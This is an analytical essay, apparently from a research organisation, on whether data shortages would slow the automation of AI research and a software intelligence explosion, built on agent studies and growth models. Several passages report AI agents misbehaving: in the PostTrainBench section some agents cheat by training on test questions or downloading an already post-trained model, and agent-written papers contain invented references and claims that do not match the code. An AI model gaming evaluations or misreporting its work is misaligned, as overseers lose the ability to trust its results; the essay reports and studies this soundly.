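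An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, against 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading conference. However, the same reviewer scored accepted human papers only slightly higher than rejected ones (5.59 against 5.34), while human reviewers had put them a point and a half apart. When Zhang and colleagues had agents review the papers with access to the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. They judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference, and that the experiments were the main weakness.

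| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work departs from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

To test whether the agents had lacked computing power, the team had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed graphics chips, using faster chips and making three attempts at each. The average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limit was the agent's ability to design experiments. This is convincing for Codex, which planned fewer than six experiments per paper and often described the result as a pilot study. But the test can't rule out that compute would limit a better researcher, who would have planned larger experiments and needed the faster chips.

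Newer models had some of the same trouble in November 2026, when Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, which is mostly research about AI rather than model training. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reports that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

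Agents do much better when a research problem has a clear score. In one experiment at Anthropic, the task was to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and get as close as possible to the result of training on correct labels. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Chan and colleagues write that AI systems found better solutions on their own. Methods that learn more from poor labels reduce the need to supply good ones.

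### Judgement, compute or missing records

Some of these failures have little to do with a shortage of data. The three agents in Zhang and colleagues' study worked on the same topics with the same guidelines, and their developers could all train them on the published literature. Yet Kimi Code's papers failed to match the underlying work about 15 times as often as Codex's. Differences in training can probably explain so large a gap, but a lack of public research records can't. More training should help, because a program can check a reported number against the log it came from.

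Thin experiments look more like poor judgement. The agents spent almost no time revising compared with running experiments, so they could have thought more but didn't. More thinking may not be enough, though, if a model can't recognise better work, as in Epoch AI's test.

Compute is clearly scarce at AI companies. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its Astra models, and within a week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models' experiments onto about 85% of the freed chips. A laboratory that can fill idle chips that quickly has more experiments than it can run. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 had described such a backlog.

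Missing data matters most in choosing which of those experiments to run. Published papers report results but leave out failed runs and abandoned ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested how useful such records are. They gave models pairs of research ideas from conference papers and asked which had performed better in experiments. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance. A system built on GPT-4.1, which they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, was right 77% of the time. On pairs about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts.

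The models had therefore lacked examples of this kind of judgement, and old papers could supply them. But someone has already selected the ideas that appear in papers, so the pairs teach models little about spotting hopeless ones. Very important ideas are also rare, and one PhD student told Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than the exceptions.

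The companies are now collecting the missing data on how to do research as people correct their agents. In the six months before OpenAI's report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Each intervention shows what an experienced researcher noticed and the agent missed. People can make these corrections only as fast as they work, and the corrections will become rarer as people supervise agents less. After that, a laboratory can still have agents predict the results of experiments, run the experiments and train on the outcomes, so it would need more compute to make up for the missing data.

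This judgement appears to be improving. According to The Next Web, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People also go wrong at such points, so Claude would probably compare less well on everyday decisions. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning.

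### What researchers expect to be the limit

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Factors that could limit or change the path to automated AI research came up in 16 of the interviews, including compute in 11 and data in 5. One scientist at a leading company saw no necessary limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

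Fifteen of the researchers separated coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas. Another said that human time stops being a constraint once a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. The models that preferred their own output in Epoch AI's test had not fully reached that point.

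A count of five against eleven is weak evidence that data matters less than compute. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and someone who never mentioned data may not have thought of it. The categories also overlap. If models lack research taste partly because nobody has recorded enough of it, as the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests, some people who named creativity or taste were describing a shortage of data.

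### Testing a thousand datasets

If agents could curate data, they would relieve a data shortage. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining datasets look like ones automated researchers could have found by running ablations with different selections of text. When researchers tested every combination of old and new recipes with old and new datasets, the datasets gave the larger gains. If Greenblatt is right, progress on data might speed up a great deal once AI does the research.

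The tests are cheap at small scale. A processor such as Nvidia's H100 can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a run of 10^19 operations takes

10^19/(4 × 10^14) = 25,000 seconds,

or about 7 hours. Testing a thousand candidate datasets takes about 7,000 processor-hours. If an hour costs $3, that is $21,000, or $21 per dataset, which is far less than laboratories pay an expert for a single training task. With a thousand processors, the results arrive the same evening.

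Faster thinking doesn't shorten the 7 hours each test takes. If each round of tests depends on the last, a laboratory can run only about 24 rounds a week. If each of a million automated researchers ran one such test a day, the tests would occupy about 290,000 processors, in addition to those running the researchers.

Programs can already beat people at part of data curation. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing the proportions in which to mix training text from different sources. The researchers trained 512 models with a million parameters each on different mixtures, then fitted an equation to the results to predict how other mixtures would do. A billion-parameter model trained on the predicted best mixture did better than 64 others trained on different mixtures. The method also beat mixtures chosen by people, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. By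 the usual estimate, training all 512 small models took about 2% as much compute as training one billion-parameter model. People still decided which sources to collect and how to divide them up.

### When small tests choose the wrong data

The better of two datasets for training a small model may not be the better one for a large model. Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured how often this happens by training models of many sizes on 25 datasets (*DataDecide*, 2025). Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two would be better for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time.

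A small test that gets one comparison in five wrong can still find most of the gain from choosing the best dataset. Suppose that the datasets' real quality and their scores in the small test both follow bell curves. Getting 80% of comparisons right then corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between quality and score, and the winner among a thousand candidates would on average have 81% of the advantage that a perfect test would have found. The laboratory would lose about a fifth of the gain to random errors, and could make up the loss by testing more candidates.

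Systematic errors do more damage, because a search through thousands of candidates will find whatever the small test overrates. For example, small tests overrate strict filters because they look best in short runs. A small test can also miss the value of data that teaches skills small models can't learn. One of Forethought's interviewees noted that training on human ratings works with GPT-3 or GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A researcher who tested a set of ratings on GPT-2 could therefore have rejected the kind of data used to train ChatGPT.

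The remedy is to retest the best candidates in larger runs, but the compute required rises quickly. At the scale of GPT-3, some 30,000 times larger than the 7-hour runs, testing one dataset would take about 210,000 processor-hours and testing a thousand would take 210 million, so a laboratory could test only a few finalists. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve predictions of large runs from small ones, but they consider it unclear by how much.

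### Agents that choose and write training data

In post-training, agents have had to find the data as well as test it. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small language model that had only been pretrained, one H100, and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent could search the web, collect or write training examples, and choose how to train the model. The best agent averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained.

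The developers had far more than the agents' ten hours and one chip, so skill doesn't fully explain the gap. One agent beat the developers on a narrower task. It got one of Google's small models to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but it had only that test to prepare for, while Google needed a model that could do many things. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained. A laboratory that let agents curate its data unsupervised would have to check for both kinds of cheating.

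Models can also improve data by rewriting it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model turn short passages into lists of their implications and then train on the lists. It then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passages without seeing them, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Rewriting made the facts easier to learn, but the facts still came from passages that people had written.

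An ablation can only rank data that the laboratory already holds, but agents can use ablations to choose more carefully what new data to buy. They could commission a hundred worked examples from accountants, measure how much these improve a model, and extrapolate the learning curve to estimate how much ten thousand would help. They could also write the instructions, find the accountants and check the work as it came in, but the accountants would still take just as long to close each set of books.

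Ranking datasets also requires a test that measures the right skill, and Mercor's survey found few or no public tests for most occupations. For example, to find the best training data for a model that helps nurses decide which patient to see first, agents would need cases with good answers before they could run the first ablation. Nurses would have to supply those cases, though a few hundred might be enough.

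## Data in models of self-accelerating AI progress

If AI agents did all of AI research, progress could accelerate into a software intelligence explosion, or it could fade because each round of improvement achieved less than the one before. Forecasters usually study this with economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which progress depends on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered. The version usually applied to AI has no separate term for data.

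### When progress feeds on itself

Let *A* be software efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can do the same thing with half the compute. Let *E* be research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. Leaving out a constant, the version that Chan and colleagues use is

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ/*A*^β.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast, and at lower values the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

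The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ/β. To keep software improving at a steady rate, effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) every time software efficiency doubles. That factor is 2.4 if *r* is 0.8, 1.8 if *r* is 1.2, and 1.4 if *r* is 1.9. Laboratories have so far got much of the extra effort by hiring. If AI did all the research, each doubling of software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many researchers, so effort would double too. That is more than enough to make progress accelerate if *r* is above 1, but too little to keep it from slowing if *r* is below 1.

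Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI progress could accelerate, using values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averaged across three fields of AI. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The speed of the acceleration depends on more than *r*. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would be the same, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. The value of 1.40 for λ is also hard to believe, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The date of a tenfold speed-up is therefore even less certain than whether progress would accelerate at all.

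### How well anyone knows r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in 2025 by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the number of people publishing papers in a field. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares published estimates with a new one based mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than train it.

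| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the first range lies entirely above 1, and even that range may be too high or too low. Training compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have needed bigger training runs, which would make *r* too high. Counting authors also misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas spread. If their numbers grew more slowly than the number of authors, total research effort did too, and *r* is too low.

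The estimated pace of software progress matters just as much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year when post-training is included. For the same growth in research effort, the tenfold figure would multiply *r* by ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, although progress may have been slower in the years the older estimates cover.

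None of these estimates separates out data. They include the gains from better text in *A* but omit the text from the inputs. A value of 1.9 for language models therefore comes from years when laboratories could find more and better text whenever they needed it, and *r* might be lower once they can't.

### Where data enters the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that includes data as a separate input. The model distinguishes the efficiency of AI software from the capability of the resulting systems. Efficiency, training compute and data together produce capability. Capable systems then help improve efficiency, as do human researchers and the compute used to run experiments and AI agents.

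Efficiency affects its own growth through two feedback loops. One is direct, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through capability, since more efficient software produces better AI systems, which do better research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

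*a* + *b* × *c* > 1,

where

- *a* is the direct effect of efficiency on the amount of new progress per month,
- *b* is the effect of capability on that progress, and
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability.

In the simpler model, *a* is 1 − β and *b* × *c* is λ, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does.

A data shortage would mainly reduce *c*. With the invented values *a* = 0.2, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, the sum is 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2, and progress accelerates. If the laboratory runs short of useful examples, a better training method adds less to what its models can do. If *c* falls to 0.35 as a result, the sum is 0.2 + 2 × 0.35 = 0.9, and progress fades. The AI researchers are as good as before and still find better methods, but those methods no longer improve the next generation of researchers enough to sustain progress.

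### Complements and substitutes

How far *c* falls depends on whether better software can replace missing data. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. A model that can check its own proofs can practise on problems it sets itself, so in that case software substitutes for human solutions. Software and data are complements when a model has to learn how nurses decide which patient to treat first, because a better optimiser does little without data on those decisions.

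Economists often describe this with a formula like the one for slow tasks in the first section. For software efficiency *A* and data *D*, with equal weights, it is

capability = (½*A*^ρ + ½*D*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The inputs are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive. If *A* and *D* both start at 1 and only *A* grows, *c* changes as follows.

| Software efficiency | *c* for strong complements (ρ = −1) | *c* for weak complements (ρ = −0.2) | *c* for substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
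|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

With the invented values of *a* and *b* above, acceleration stops once *c* falls to 0.4. With strong complements, this happens when software is 1.5 times as efficient as at the start, and with weak complements, when it is 7.6 times as efficient. With substitutes, acceleration never stops, and the loop gets stronger as software improves. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin normally and run into a data shortage later.

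Nobody has measured ρ for data. Cunningham and colleagues mention one encouraging result, that most past progress in language-model algorithms reduced the data a model needs. But in Epoch AI's article, Ho, who led the study that found this, calls it weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

The amount of data can also grow. Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more data, which improves the AI further. They expect such loops to be slower than the software loop. A laboratory that doubles its revenue can hire twice as many accountants to write training tasks, but it has to earn the revenue before it can hire them.

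A data shortage also matters less if it affects skills that AI research doesn't use. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI systems could get better at AI research faster and faster while a lack of data held back their nursing or sales work.

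Automating AI research may produce a growth spurt instead of lasting acceleration if agents speed up a part of the work that has little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses chips at half their maximum efficiency, agents can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining text similarly gives laboratories only a one-time boost. They think post-training data could be easier to expand because AI systems could help design the training environments.

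### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also compare their condition with recent figures. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. One point is a small step, about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. They rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research productivity per point × 6.5 > 1.

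They set the returns to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They derive the 6.5 from the relation between training compute and index scores, assuming that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in compute. Each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%.

The gain so far appears to be smaller, at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

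The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed pace of software progress. With Ho's figure of tenfold a year, the returns would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, already below the 9%. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the returns and raise the threshold again.

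The figure of 6.5 comes from models whose datasets grew along with their compute, so it partly reflects the extra data. If a data shortage reduced it to 4, each point would have to raise research productivity by 25%. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what laboratories spend on data, so outsiders cannot yet say how likely such a drop is.

### A delay or a lower return

A laboratory's progress could accelerate even if it had to wait for data. If collecting data made every step take three times as long, a tenfold speed-up in the timeline from Chan and colleagues would take 51 months instead of 17. Each doubling would still take 76% as long as the one before, because *r* would not change. Companies and governments would have nearly three more years to prepare for the explosion.

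If each round of research improves the laboratory's software less because useful examples are running out, *r* falls, even if the laboratory never has to wait for data. Once *r* is below 1, progress fades, however fast the researchers think. Early on, a delay and a lower *r* could look alike from outside, since both make progress slower than expected. Later doublings would get quicker if data only causes a delay, but slower if *r* has fallen below 1.

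Some waits don't get shorter as research speeds up. Suppose half a month of today's 4.5-month doubling time is a wait for people to use a new model and report what went wrong. Nine doublings would then take 20 months instead of 17, which is a small delay. But no doubling could ever take less than half a month, so progress would level off at no more than nine times today's speed.

Trammell finds similar possible outcomes when the limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the ability to coordinate them improves quickly but not as quickly as their numbers grow, a slower explosion still happens. If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. By the same reasoning, how fast the supply of data can grow as software improves matters more than how much data a laboratory has at the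 start.

### If the gains from data stopped

A rough calculation shows how much a lower return would matter. Suppose a share *q* of past software progress came from better data, and that source dries up. If *r* shrinks in proportion, it becomes *r*(1 − *q*), and progress accelerates only if

*q* < 1 − 1/*r*.

For progress to accelerate, data's share of past progress has to be below 17% if *r* = 1.2 and below 47% if *r* = 1.9. At Tadepalli's estimate of *r* = 1.07, losing 7% of past progress would be enough to prevent acceleration.

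The small pretraining experiment that Dwarkesh published, which crossed old and new datasets with old and new model recipes, suggests a much larger share. Newer data was worth 12 times the compute and newer recipes 3.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is

ln(12)/(ln(12) + ln(3.7)) = 2.48/3.79 = 66%.

With *q* = 0.66, even an *r* of 1.9 falls to about 0.65. *r* would have to start at about 2.9 or more to stay above 1. Taken at face value, these numbers rule out an explosion if progress on data stops.

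There are good reasons not to take them at face value. The experiment used tiny models, which gain most from carefully chosen text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study that found filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Over a longer period, Gundlach and colleagues attributed at most a factor of three to better datasets, out of a total gain of 22,000. That is 11% on a logarithmic scale, which is below both thresholds. But the 22,000 comes from tests of how well models predict a fixed text, which would miss much of the benefit of data chosen to teach a model to answer questions.

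Progress on data would also not stop completely. Even if new internet text ran short, automated researchers could still test new selections of existing text, write exercises and build training environments. If data's share was 66%, they would have to sustain about 28% of the gains from data to stay above the threshold at *r* = 1.9, and about 75% at *r* = 1.2. They could plausibly sustain 28% without new human data, but 75% would be much harder.

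The assumption that *r* shrinks in proportion is also doubtful. Researchers may have worked on data because it was the easiest way to improve a model. Beren, who credits data with most past progress, thinks algorithms might become the main source of progress as the easy gains from data run out. He sees signs of this in laboratories' adoption of new model designs and optimisers. In that case, *r* would fall by less than *q* implies. It would fall by more if new algorithms depended on new data, as reinforcement learning for office work depends on simulated offices.

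Tadepalli's model suggests that the effect of a data shortage depends on which kind of progress it slows, as well as on its size. For progress to accelerate in the model, AI must both take over more research tasks and get cheaper to run on the tasks it already does, with returns above 1 for each. The returns are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. By the formula above, a shortage that kept AI from learning new tasks would have to remove 71% of the gains to stop acceleration, compared with 7% for a shortage that slowed efficiency. All these inputs are uncertain, and when Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases.

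### When compute is the real limit

A shortage of compute could lower *r* in a similar way, so evidence of falling returns wouldn't show that data was the cause. Some improvements, such as the transformer, give larger gains in larger training runs. According to Forethought, Gundlach and colleagues project a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the progress depended on growing compute. Removing that half would reduce an *r* of 1.9 to 0.96, even with no shortage of data.

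This figure shouldn't be added to data's 66%, because the two overlap. Larger training runs use more text, so some of the gains from growing compute also required larger datasets. The 21,400 figure is also extrapolated from small experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how compute could hold back better algorithms:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, capability rises with *A* until *A* reaches 100, then stays at 10,000 however much the algorithms improve. From inside the laboratory, this would look like a data shortage, since good new ideas would stop producing better models. The laboratory could tell the difference by training a larger model on the same data. If the new ideas started working again, compute had been the limit.

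Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed number of chips, automated researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds, and Cunningham and colleagues think this might still make rapid self-improvement possible. Forethought adds that today's larger computers may make very different algorithms worth finding, so future progress could be faster or slower than the past rate suggests.

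Compute for experiments is a separate constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Suppose compute made up the rest, and each input contributed to progress in proportion to its cost. If only the number of researchers grew, *r* would fall to a third of its value, for example from 1.9 to 0.63. But more efficient software also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, as Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, so the number of experiments wouldn't stay fixed.

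The formula for complements gives a maximum speed here too. If researchers and compute have equal weight and compute stays fixed, unlimited thinking can make progress at most 6 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, or 32 times at ρ = −0.2. Davidson considers values between −0.2 and 0 most likely, and gives a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year without more hardware. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

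Agents can also run out of good ideas even when they have enough data. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear score. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Better judgement would have helped these agents more than another dataset.

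Data and compute may partly substitute for each other. Ho pointed to a year of gains without much growth in training compute. If better training environments explain those gains, automated researchers might continue to make progress on a fixed number of chips by building more environments. Compute would then look less limiting, but the supply of tasks and reliable checkers would matter more.

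## The dispute over whether data would slow an intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2026 report on data bottlenecks, thinks a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI could take over AI research and still need long practice in the wider economy before it became good at most other work. Both expect AI to surpass people eventually, but they disagree mainly about how long it would take.

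Davidson divides the path into three phases. In the first, AI companies scale up their models until a company could make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The intelligence explosion follows, and then AI learns the rest of the economy's jobs. Davidson roughly estimates that, at the end of the first phase, people and AI together would do ten times as much research as people alone, which would roughly triple the pace of software progress and double the pace of AI progress overall.

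The disagreement is about higher-quality data and data on skills that existing datasets don't cover. Davidson isn't worried about the quantity of data during an intelligence explosion, because software progress doesn't depend on ever larger datasets and a laboratory can use the same dataset in every experiment.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed told Transformer that data would slow an explosion from the start, because AI first has to master research. Researchers have to design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of what they know isn't written down, and some of what AI would need depends on studies nobody has done. Building models that learn more from each example wouldn't help where no examples exist.

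As an example, Reed imagines every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. Reed suspects that the AI company would need months of recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years.

Chip manufacturing is a poor test of a software explosion, which by definition needs no new hardware. AI research is also easier to record than chip manufacturing because it happens mostly on computers. Davidson adds that an AI company can see where its models fail at the work it wants them to do, then write demonstrations, tests and training environments to fix those failures. Reed makes a similar exception for coding, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

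Even so, Forethought's report accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. How long the delay lasts depends on how well reinforcement learning generalises. If practice at one research task does little to improve a model at the others, companies will have to build data for most parts of the work. Reed thinks they already have to. He cites the company Mechanize, which describes a training environment as one engineer's week of work fixing one failure in a leading model. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter predicts that laboratories will have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments by the time AI research is automated, and gives this as a main reason to doubt a software-only explosion.

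That sum would cover every kind of office work, and AI research needs only part of it. It matters more whether an agent can do the engineer's week of work. If it can, a laboratory could run thousands of such agents at once, as long as it could afford the compute.

Some research skills are hard to turn into practice tasks. Interconnects reports that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the mathematics and reasoning of Tülu 3, an open model. Its developers discovered this by luck rather than by optimising a score. A reader replied that a laboratory can measure whether an idea improved a model and train automated researchers on the outcome, at least in small experiments. The study in which a model learned from 6,000 pairs of old research ideas supports this reply for ordinary ideas. It is weaker evidence about surprises like the one in Tülu 3, which few researchers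 would have thought to list as candidates.

### Data better than experts can supply

Davidson calls the best data that a company can readily get from experts or their existing work the "human-quality ceiling". A good student's solution falls below the ceiling, and an expert's is close to it. Companies can bring a dataset nearer to the ceiling by filtering out web text far below it and by hiring experts. In Project Mercury, for example, OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI builds better financial models than the bankers do, it can learn little more from their demonstrations, and the company has to create better data from scratch.

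Davidson thinks this will be harder but possible, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An expert can set a problem that no person can solve and still recognise a solution. The AI's successful attempts are then better than anything the expert could have demonstrated. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Lean checked, shows that such data can exist.

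A laboratory can also have a model think for a long time about each example, train the next model to reach the same result more directly, and repeat the process. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. At the earlier price of $15 per million tokens for training tasks, 10 million tokens of thinking would cost $150, the same as an hour of a banker's time. That may be affordable, though a laboratory would want many examples and has other uses for its chips.

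Longer thinking is less certain to produce a better example. In the R-Zero experiment, the majority answers that a model trained on became less reliable as the questions got harder. No proof checker can verify a financial model, and a hundred extra hours of thought could make the spreadsheet more elaborate without correcting a wrong guess about next year's sales.

Davidson points out that training data in many fields is already close to the ceiling. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster fits this argument, but it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where the ceiling matters least. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also suggests that developers may overcome a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly" by training AI on its own interactions.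 These include interactions in the real world as well as in simulations, so the suggestion doesn't depend on AI learning everything inside a data centre.

### Techniques without textbooks

Today's models learned about the transformer mainly from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that discuss or use it, rather than from the paper that introduced it. No such material will exist when AI invents a successor. Forethought's report calls the resulting disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

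Davidson expects early AI researchers to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but worse at learning from a few examples. They might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind on methods they had just invented. A company could add the papers introducing a new method to the next model's training data, but a handful of papers would not replace millions of varied examples. The company might also slow progress by passing over a promising technique because its models would use it badly.

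AI could write the missing textbooks. At $15 per million tokens, a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15,000. However, a useful tutorial warns about mistakes that someone has already made. Physicists understand general relativity much better now than Einstein did in 1917 because they have spent a century working with it. AI would have to gain that kind of understanding of a new training method by running experiments, which use far more compute than writing the documents.

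AI also has an advantage when a technique is brand new. No person has ten years' experience with it, and thousands of copies of an AI system can practise it at once and pool what they learn. Davidson expects the tax to apply each time the company's models adopt a major new technique, until they can learn from a few examples about as well as a person can, at which point new techniques would be no harder for AI to learn than for people.

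### Does the handicap stay the same?

Davidson expects progress to accelerate anyway, mainly because he thinks the loss of human data makes every step harder by about the same proportion. In an example from Forethought's report, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 month from there to superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast.

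The result depends on the handicap being proportional. The table compares that assumption with two others.

| Effect of the data shortage | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month |
| Each step takes 50% longer | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Each step takes 2 months longer | 6 months | 3 months |
| The first takes 50% longer, the second six times as long | 6 months | 6 months |

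With a fixed delay, progress still accelerates, but less. With a handicap that grows fast enough, it doesn't accelerate at all. Suppose each step would normally take a fraction *s* of the time of the one before, and the factor by which data lengthens a step grows by *g* each time. The ratio becomes *s* × *g*, so progress accelerates only if

*g* < 1/*s*.

In the timeline from Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. Acceleration would stop if the handicap grew by about 32% with every doubling (1/0.76 ≈ 1.32). In Davidson's example, the handicap would have to grow fourfold in one step.

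Davidson argues that neither step can draw on human data, so the lack of it can't hurt the second more than the first. But the size of the handicap depends on how hard the replacement data is to make. As AI moves further beyond human ability, good examples may take longer to think up, and fewer people will be able to check them. A reader of Forethought's report raised a related problem, that good research judgement has to keep up as the field advances. If a model needs many examples to acquire that judgement, faster progress leaves it less time to collect them. But better AI should be better at making data and learning from it, which would shrink the handicap. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so it is only a reasonable guess that the two steps are equally handicapped.

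Davidson describes a case in which the ceiling would make acceleration more likely. If good data gets gradually harder to obtain as it approaches human quality, past progress already includes a small extra slowdown every year. These slowdowns would end above the ceiling, so progress would be faster than the old trend implied. Davidson finds this less plausible, because extracting knowledge that people already have is quite different from creating new data.

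Davidson would be surprised if the data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement with little room for error. If the paradigm tax and the human-quality ceiling each made every step take 50% longer, and the effects multiplied, the explosion would take 2.25 times as long. To keep it from taking more than twice as long, each could add at most about 41%. The estimate also leaves out any delay before AI takes over research, which may be the longest delay.

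### Practice outside the laboratory

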